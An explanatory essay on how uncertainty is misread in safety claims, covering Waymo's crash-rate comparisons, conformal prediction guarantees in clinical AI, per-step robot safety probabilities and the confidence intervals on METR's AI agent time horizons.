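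Sampling error is a minor worry for the combined figure, and the fairness of the human benchmark is a bigger one. Waymo takes the benchmark from police reports in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but does not adjust for the time of day. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than sixfold to account for the whole difference. That seems very unlikely, especially as human drivers fail to report some crashes.

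In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a similar result. They examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

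Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes of several companies' driverless cars with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but when the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. That gap is in injuries per crash, so the 42% cannot be applied to Waymo's reduction per mile. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and it reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

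### What it shows about deaths

The "95% fewer" figure covers "serious injury or worse" as a whole and does not apply to deaths alone, though a reader could easily think it does because the category includes them. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in them.

In the IIHS data for the same cities and years, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whereas RAND counted deaths. At the IIHS rate, one would expect roughly 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, which would happen to equally risky human drivers about a third of the time. Teoh and colleagues report the ratio of the two rates as 0.00 without an interval, but the 95% interval would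 extend to more than three times the human rate.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Any number of Waymo's three serious crashes could have been fatal. If none was, the upper end of the interval would be about 62% of the human rate, which would be fairly good evidence that the cars reduce deaths. If all three were, the upper end would be about 147%, so the cars could still have a higher death rate than human drivers.

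Someone could also wrongly conclude that Waymo has almost passed RAND's test because its total is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles. The test requires a record with no deaths, and it uses a death rate for all American roads, including motorways, which the Waymo comparison leaves out.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in control of one of the vehicles. The software avoided all the crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. Serious injuries and deaths also share many causes, such as speeding and drunk driving. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, and an assessor could use them to set a prior, but they don't measure a death rate on the road.

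### New software, cities and roads

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in road safety research and notes that most of the miles are recent. More than four-fifths date from after 2024. But the record is an average over past versions, and a regulator usually has to decide about the next one.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's record counts as evidence about a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that an assessor with the 90% prior required, and the assessor wants the same assurance about the new version.

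| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last case, the old record helps little. By the same formula, the new version would need about 194 million miles if the old one had never driven. The figures also apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

Waymo could test each major version's serious-injury rate separately. Human drivers in its areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show a lower rate at 95% confidence. Waymo drives that far in about three and a half weeks. At the IIHS rate for fatal crashes, the same test would take about 136 million miles, or eight months. A company that changes its software more often than every eight months can't collect enough evidence about deaths for any one version.

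Crash rates in a new city can be higher or lower than people expect. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues still warn that their results may not hold in future locations or for other companies.

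Waymo has driven few miles on freeways (motorways) and leaves them out of its comparison, which also includes no cities with significant snowfall. Much of its driving seems to have been on slow streets. In the IIHS study, 48% of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. A company that moves onto faster roads can't assume that its injury record will be as good there.

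### How companies, officials and the press state the results

Waymo explains statistical significance by writing that when an interval excludes zero, "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance". This is a version of the inversion error. It is harmless here because, if the cars were as risky as human drivers, the probability of three or fewer serious crashes would be far below one in a billion. But the same wording would mislead readers about a result that only just reached significance.

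Waymo also announced the latest figures as "20x fewer" serious crashes without giving the interval, which runs from about 7 to more than 90 times fewer. Multiples like this exaggerate small differences in the count. With one more serious crash, the headline would have been "14x fewer".

Waymo said in its June update that its results had "reached statistical significance in Atlanta", which was true of airbag and injury crashes. It also said that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes there, while Waymo had none. Drivers as risky as humans would have had none about 30% of the time, so this comparison shows very little. Waymo does not claim that the difference is significant, but a quick reader could easily assume so.

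In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans "does not mean" a deployment is safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

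Press coverage sometimes left out these conditions. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) omits them from its headline. The article also reports an advantage in nearly all types of crash, including head-on collisions, but Waymo had three of those, and the 95% interval runs from 86% fewer to 38% more. Quartz (2026) wrote that Waymo's figures compared its cars with people driving "identical routes", but the benchmark covers human driving across the same areas. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) did better by reporting the differences between cities and the small sample in Austin.

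The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, responded on the day the IIHS study appeared. Its statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), which Colorado's transport department republished on its website, correctly describes the 68% as a reduction in crashes that people would report to the police. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, then contrasts the demand for flawless driverless cars with the number of people human drivers kill. The statement doesn't say that the study found fewer deaths, but a legislator who read the two figures together could still believe it did, even though the expected number of fatal crashes in the study was only about one.

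## Prediction sets that are right 90% of the time on average

Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach a guarantee to an AI model's answers, replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is an average over many cases, just as Waymo's injury record is an average over cities, roads and versions of its software. A doctor could easily mistake it for a statement about a particular patient.

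### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a clinic has a model that examines a photograph of a skin complaint and gives each possible diagnosis a probability. Models are often overconfident, so the clinic can't take these probabilities at face value. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, corrects for this in four steps:

1. The clinic sets aside 99 photographs that it did not use to train the model and whose true diagnoses it knows. These form the calibration set.
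2. It scores each one by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Say this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis and 0.10 for melanoma, the prediction set contains eczema and psoriasis but not melanoma.

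The threshold is the 90th score because 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. The extra one stands for the new patient, whose score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it does not exceed the threshold and the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, for an error rate α,

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

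Prediction sets can be right 90% of the time on average however bad the model is, but a bad model needs longer lists to reach that rate. A set that includes every possible diagnosis is always right, but it is useless because it doesn't rule anything out.

The guarantee's one condition is that the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them all together. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the model's training data need not meet this condition. But if patients start to send blurrier photographs, or a new rash spreads through the town, the 90% may no longer hold.

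### What the average leaves open

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all patients. If one group makes up 90% of patients and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of that group but only 45% of the rest, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee would also hold with 100% coverage in the larger group and none in the smaller one.

Rare conditions are especially at risk of being left out of the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) expresses marginal coverage as an average of the coverage for each possible answer, weighted by how common that answer is. If 1% of the clinic's patients have melanoma, the sets could omit it for every patient who has it and still reach 90% coverage, provided they were right for about 91% of the other patients.

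Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment. A doctor who rules out melanoma because it is not in the set needs to know how often the set includes melanoma when the patient has it, and the 90% figure does not measure that.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. The clinic calibrates only once, and a different 99 photographs would have produced a different threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the distribution of the resulting coverage, which in the clinic's case is a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Under this distribution, about 46% of calibration sets lead to true coverage below 90%, and about 6% lead to coverage below 85%.

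A larger calibration set makes coverage more reliable. Only about half of calibration sets with 99 cases give coverage between 88% and 92%. With 1,000 cases, the share is about 96%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a widely used tutorial, describes 1,000 cases as enough for most purposes. But more cases only bring the average closer to 90%, and don't raise coverage for the tenth of patients who have 45% coverage.

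Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes exact guarantees of this kind as impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 has an unusual skin type on which the model always fails. About 90% of calibration sets with 1,000 cases would contain no such patient, and would look like data from a population in which the model never had this problem. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every individual, whatever the population is like, has to allow for the possibility that any patient belongs to such a group. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier proofs, that only trivial sets can meet this guarantee when cases differ along a continuous scale, such as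 age or the size of a mole.

If the clinic assumes that similar patients have similar diagnoses, it can learn about one patient from others like them, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

Coverage can be fairly even in practice. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets for photographs of objects, with a target coverage of 95%. When they grouped ordinary images by the size of their prediction sets, coverage in the groups they report ranged only from 94.6% to 97.8%. They had to measure this, because the guarantee alone would have allowed much larger differences.

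### Medical papers that call the guarantee personal

Hullman and colleagues say that applied researchers occasionally misinterpret split conformal prediction as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this to the misreading of confidence intervals in the Dutch survey of psychologists, and cite two medical papers from 2023.

One of these is *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues. They write that conformal prediction turns a rough, population-level notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". They add that, under some general assumptions, the shortlist is "guaranteed to contain the patient's true diagnosis" at a confidence level the clinician chooses, such as 95%. A clinician would naturally read this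 as a 95% probability that the shortlist contains the diagnosis of the patient at hand.

The commentary's main complaint is that AI tools that are accurate on average cannot reliably answer a patient who asks, "Are you sure?" Conformal prediction has the same limitation, because its 95% is also an average. The list it produces is specific to the patient, and a longer list usually signals a harder case, but the confidence level attached to the list is not specific to the patient.

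All four of its authors later co-wrote *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the guarantee correctly. The paper says that the sets are specific to each individual but the guarantee "is only marginal", and that patients who are under-represented in the calibration data are more likely to have low coverage. It treats personal guarantees as a goal that researchers have not yet reached.

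The other paper, *An Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Approach for Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2023), is a less clear case. It never calls the guarantee "individualized". It says that conformal prediction can "quantify reliable levels of individual uncertainty", but a few lines later it correctly defines the error rate as an expected one.

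Their results show why the difference matters. They predicted which of three outcomes breast cancer patients would have from treatment before surgery. If the prediction set from an MRI scan contained a single outcome, their system accepted it and spared the patient a biopsy. Otherwise, it required biopsy data. A wrong set therefore matters most for patients with single-outcome sets.

In one version with a 90% target, the sets contained the true outcome for 88% of all patients but only 82% of those with a single-outcome set. Across the six versions tested at that target, coverage of single-outcome sets ranged from 82% to 90%. These figures are rough because single-outcome sets were rare. In the 82% version, they made up about 5% of a test group of about 72 patients. The calibration set was also small, at about 48 patients, so by the beta formula true coverage could easily be anywhere from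 83% to 98%.

Some researchers aim for more than coverage on average. Fröhlich, Ramos and colleagues (2024) describe the risk estimates of their breast ultrasound tool, *PersonalizedUS*, as "personalized" on the basis of local coverage, meaning coverage among patients with similar features. Local coverage justifies the word better than average coverage does, although it still describes a group of patients rather than one person.

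### Guarantees for groups

A clinic can divide its calibration cases into groups, such as age bands, and compute a separate threshold for each. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives every group its own 90% guarantee. In the example of 95% and 45% coverage, it would raise coverage for the badly served tenth to about 90%, as long as the clinic could identify those patients in advance.

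The drawback is that each group's threshold depends on fewer cases. If 1,000 calibration cases include 99 from the smaller group, that group's coverage will vary as widely as in the clinic's original example. A group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% guarantee, 19 for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer cases, the guarantee holds only if the set lists every possible answer.

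Groups can also be defined by the true answer, so that the sets include melanoma for at least 90% of melanoma patients. Ding and colleagues studied this kind of guarantee for plant and animal identification, using image collections with 1,081 and 8,142 species. Many rare species have few photographs, so guaranteeing coverage for each species makes the sets extremely large, while the ordinary method gives short lists that often omit the correct species when it is rare.

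They propose two compromises. One divides the model's probability for each answer by how common that answer is. If eczema accounts for 30% of the clinic's patients and melanoma for 1%, eczema's 0.55 becomes about 1.8 and melanoma's 0.10 becomes 10, so melanoma is now added to the list first. This keeps the 90% average and tends to raise coverage of rare answers, but it doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for a particular answer. The other sets each answer's threshold between the ordinary threshold and the one specific to that answer. With a 90% target, it formally guarantees an average of only 80%, though coverage in their tests stayed close to the target.

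A guarantee for a group is still an average over that group. Prediction sets that contain the right answer for 90% of women over 60 may do so much less often for those with dark skin. To guarantee 90% for these women too, the clinic would have to treat them as a separate group and have enough calibration cases from that group.

### What people do with prediction sets

Experiments show that prediction sets can help people even though the guarantee holds only on average. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set with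 about the same coverage as those three answers.

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed suggestions in all three tasks, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets had the advantages of being shorter, with between 1.7 and 2.5 answers on average, and of showing by their length how sure the model was. The sets did not consistently make people faster. In two of the three tasks, the model's own top answer was more accurate than people who had its help.

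The researchers told participants the coverage rate, and participants chose an answer from the set about that often. In the photograph task, for instance, the stated coverage was 94% and participants chose from the set 95% of the time. This match does not show that they understood the guarantee, because someone with no other information should choose from such a set every time. The match could also have arisen because people and the model usually agreed.

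Zhang and colleagues gave 600 people a harder task, labeling 16 images each from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, another saw the model's top answer, another saw its top ten, and the last saw a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Twelve of each person's images were heavily distorted, for example by blur or frost, which violated the exchangeability condition.

Over all images, people with no help were right 41% of the time, and the three kinds of help raised this to 63%, 64% and 66% respectively. The sets did worst on easy distorted images, where people who used them were right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for people who saw only the top answer. They did better on hard ones:

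| Hard distorted images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

When the sets were larger, people did as well without them. Both kinds of set contained the correct label for 90% of these images, although the guarantee no longer applied, so people often failed to choose the correct label when the set included it. A buyer who took 90% coverage to mean 90% correct decisions would greatly overestimate how often people choose correctly.

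People also overestimated how much the sets helped. They offered an average of $1.78 to use the same display again, but the sets had raised expected earnings by only about $0.98. They overvalued the other two displays by similar amounts, so the overestimation is not specific to conformal prediction.

Neither experiment asked participants what the coverage rate meant, so the results cannot show how many users would mistake it for the probability that the set is right in the case in front of them. The participants were also members of the public rather than doctors or officials.

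That misreading would do the most harm where people must choose from the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, which suggested that people are more accurate under this rule than when they can overrule the set, provided the model is well calibrated. But if the sets contain the correct answer for only 45% of patients in a group, a doctor who must choose from them could be right at most 45% of the time for that group, however skilled.

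### Guarantees per step and per run

A coverage rate or safety probability often applies to a single prediction or action, but the people affected care about the whole journey or task. If a robot has a 99.9% chance of completing each step safely, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps safely is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Steps | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|
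| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, the robot would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Without independence, a buyer can infer almost nothing about the safety of a run from the rate per step. If every run of 1,000 steps contained exactly one failure, at a random point, each step would be 99.9% safe but no run would be safe. If instead one run in 1,000 failed at every step and the others never failed, each step would be just as safe, but so would 99.9% of runs. A buyer therefore needs to ask for the rate per run, or for evidence of how failures cluster.

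Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) apply this reasoning to robots and self-driving cars in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. A self-driving car predicts a range of paths that nearby drivers might take over the next few seconds, and plans a route that avoids them. If the range has at least a 99.9% chance of containing the true path, the car has a 99.9% safety guarantee for that period. Cheng and colleagues found that almost all published guarantees allowed a failure probability of 0.1% or more. For a car that plans 10 seconds ahead, 0.1% means one violation every 10,000 seconds, or about every three hours of driving.

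They argue that safety-critical systems need a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per period, which would allow one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving. They estimate from American road data that human drivers' failure probability is already below 1 in 10 million.

A failure probability of 0.001 is an upper limit, so a car with this guarantee may fail much less often. A driver who leaves the predicted range also may not hit anything. These robots may therefore crash less often than every three hours, but their guarantees are far too weak to establish that they are safe.

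Developers cannot simply choose a stricter number, because they have too little data about rare behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tested common prediction models on drone recordings of German motorways. They made the task easier by giving the models the lane each car was heading for and testing only situations similar to those in the training data. Even so, models based on a bell curve gave reasonable predictions only down to failure probabilities of about 1 in 100. For rarer events, the models were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

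Methods that do not assume a bell curve need enormous amounts of data. Cheng and colleagues estimate that accurate limits at 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. They extended a straight-line trend far beyond their data to get this estimate, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a theoretical lower bound supports the trend.

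Conformal prediction would have the same problem, because at that error rate it needs about 100 million calibration cases before it can exclude any path. If each case is 10 seconds of motorway driving at 100 kilometres per hour, that is about 28 million kilometres. This is far less than trillions, but the guarantee would hold only on average over all traffic, whereas Cheng and colleagues wanted limits that hold in each kind of situation.

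Engineers can achieve very low failure rates by combining independent sensors. Two that each fail once in 10,000 uses will fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this works for predictions of human behaviour, because the predictions would not fail independently. They suggest relying partly on rules of the road instead, such as the rule that a driver who yields to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. The guarantee would hold only as long as drivers obeyed those rules, and showing that drivers break them less than once in 100 million times would again take a vast amount of data.

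## Error bars on METR's time horizon for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. This is an average over many tasks, but readers can easily mistake it for a guarantee about a single one.

METR's time-horizon chart has reached people far outside the field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but does not suggest that either man misread it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable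 AI.

METR publishes a wide confidence interval with each estimate. But in January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, wrote that many people overstate how precise the estimates are.

### How METR computes the horizon

The test METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involved software, and the tasks took humans from a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR paid skilled professionals to do timed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours gave a length of two hours. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it used an expert's estimate.

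An agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

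METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. These estimates imply a β of roughly 0.72 and the following success rates.

| Time a human would take | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 42 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 41% |
| 20 hours | 26% |

### What the interval covers

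The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top is 11 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, as METR's chart suggested at the time, that gap equals about 14 months of progress. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR computes the interval by bootstrapping, which reuses the data to imitate repeated tests. It draws task families at random from the real list, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, METR discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The interval shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind.

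Drawing whole families matters because repeated attempts at a task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

A few tasks can change an estimate greatly. In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, without the 34 publicly available tasks. The estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop reflected how few long tasks there were.

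Both figures are well inside the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the estimate of 12 hours literally. The upper limit deserves even less trust, because no task in the test was longer than 30 hours and the limit therefore depends on the logistic curve keeping its shape where there are no data.

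Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates. Their heavily overlapping intervals therefore do not mean that the two models may be equally capable. Kwa says the shared tasks make comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though still too rough for a gap of 10% or 20% to matter.

### What the interval leaves out

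The bootstrap always fits the same kind of curve and treats the human times as exact. Barry examined the effect of both assumptions. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to examine only the second. The table combines their results with Kwa's comparison of different kinds of work.

| Source of error | Possible effect on the 50% horizon | In the interval? |
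|---|---|---|
| Which tasks of this kind METR included | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Random error in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but possibly 0% to 60% | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher if included | No |
| A consistent error in human times as large as the usual spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |
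| Different kind of work | 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use | No |

For recent models, most of these effects are smaller than the interval, and Barry found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally kept estimates inside it. That is less true of older models. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logistic curve with a more flexible one, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

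The logistic curve can also give perverse results. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, an improvement on its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on easy tasks flattened the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

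The last row of the table matters most to anyone outside software. The bootstrap only resamples tasks that METR already has, so it cannot show how well an agent would do other kinds of work. Adding more software tasks would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to that work.

### Misreadings and who made them

The time horizon refers to the amount of human work a task represents. The first misreading on Kwa's list is that it refers to how long an agent can work alone. Agents that succeed usually finish much faster than a person would.

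An agent can fail many tasks shorter than its horizon, so it is another mistake to assume that people can safely hand over all of them. Opus 4.5 would fail about a third of two-hour tasks, according to its curve. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

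*METR Time Horizons*, a web page by the research group Epoch AI, says the figure is based on "the longest task that the model can complete", then describes the logistic curve correctly. A reader who stopped at the first description would expect the model to complete every shorter task and fail every longer one.

Press reports have made a different mistake, treating a doubling in task length as a doubling in ability. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian show that task length is a poor guide to how much better a model has become. In METR's data, tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going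 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

People misread METR's time horizon partly because hours are easy to picture but the definition behind them is not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributed the frequent misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each model, with no reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's figures therefore seem to rank models well, even where the number of minutes should not be taken literally.

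### Why the trend is firmer than the numbers

METR's main reply to its critics is that the trend matters more than any one estimate. If every estimated horizon were double the true value, the doubling time would be the same. The horizons in the original paper also ranged from seconds to about an hour, so a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

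An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the trend. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings in early 2026, according to a statistician who works with METR. Kwa acknowledges that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently wrong.

Forecasts are much less certain than the past trend. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that all four fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the horizon reaches 125 years in mid-2032, with a 95% credible interval from June 2031 to October 2033. With accelerating growth, the date is December 2029, which is outside that interval. Each interval assumes that its curve is right, so a reader who saw only one of them would be far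 too sure of the date.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hardest ones lower the success rate. METR replied that its curve already reflects this variation, since it is fitted to every task of a given length. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but did not concede that the 80% figures were right. For what was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. The statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, whose 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's. Officials who want a more reliable agent may ask for the 80% figure, but it depends more on the choice of statistical model than the 50% figure does.

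### The November 2026 update

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers.

Faisal (2026) reported the update under the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, and an agent with that time horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person that long.

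In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had made this forecast seem much too low. The November figure for public models is close to the original median. The comparison is rough, because the tasks have changed and companies have stronger unreleased models, but it shows how much one noisy estimate can sway even a specialist who knows its confidence interval.

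For the update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour horizon does not apply to this kind of work.

The gap may be just as large in ordinary office use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, Naam's projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

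Naam inferred these models' horizons from a different index of AI capabilities rather than using METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a tenth of the tasks that staff assign were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, a 33-fold gap is far larger than the error that METR's intervals allow for. The gap supports Naam's view that tasks a machine can grade are tidier than real work, a limitation that Kwa also lists.

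### When a low score is the evidence of safety

If a developer argues that an agent is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any agent with a 50% horizon above eight hours. Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, would seem exempt, but its interval extends past 20 hours. The test cannot rule out that the agent is over the limit, just as the trial of novices in a laboratory could not rule out that AI doubled their success rate. If horizons double every four months, the upper end is about eight months of average progress above the estimate.

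Correcting for errors that the interval doesn't cover can raise or lower the estimate. Barry's corrections mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models, while counting failed human attempts raises them. A developer who wanted a reassuring figure could adopt only the corrections that lower the horizon.

A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary standard for danger. According to the curve for Opus 4.5, the agent would succeed in about 26% of attempts at 20-hour tasks. Because its attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, this suggests that the agent can do some of these tasks reliably and others hardly ever. If a harmful task is one it can do reliably, a horizon of less than five hours offers no protection.

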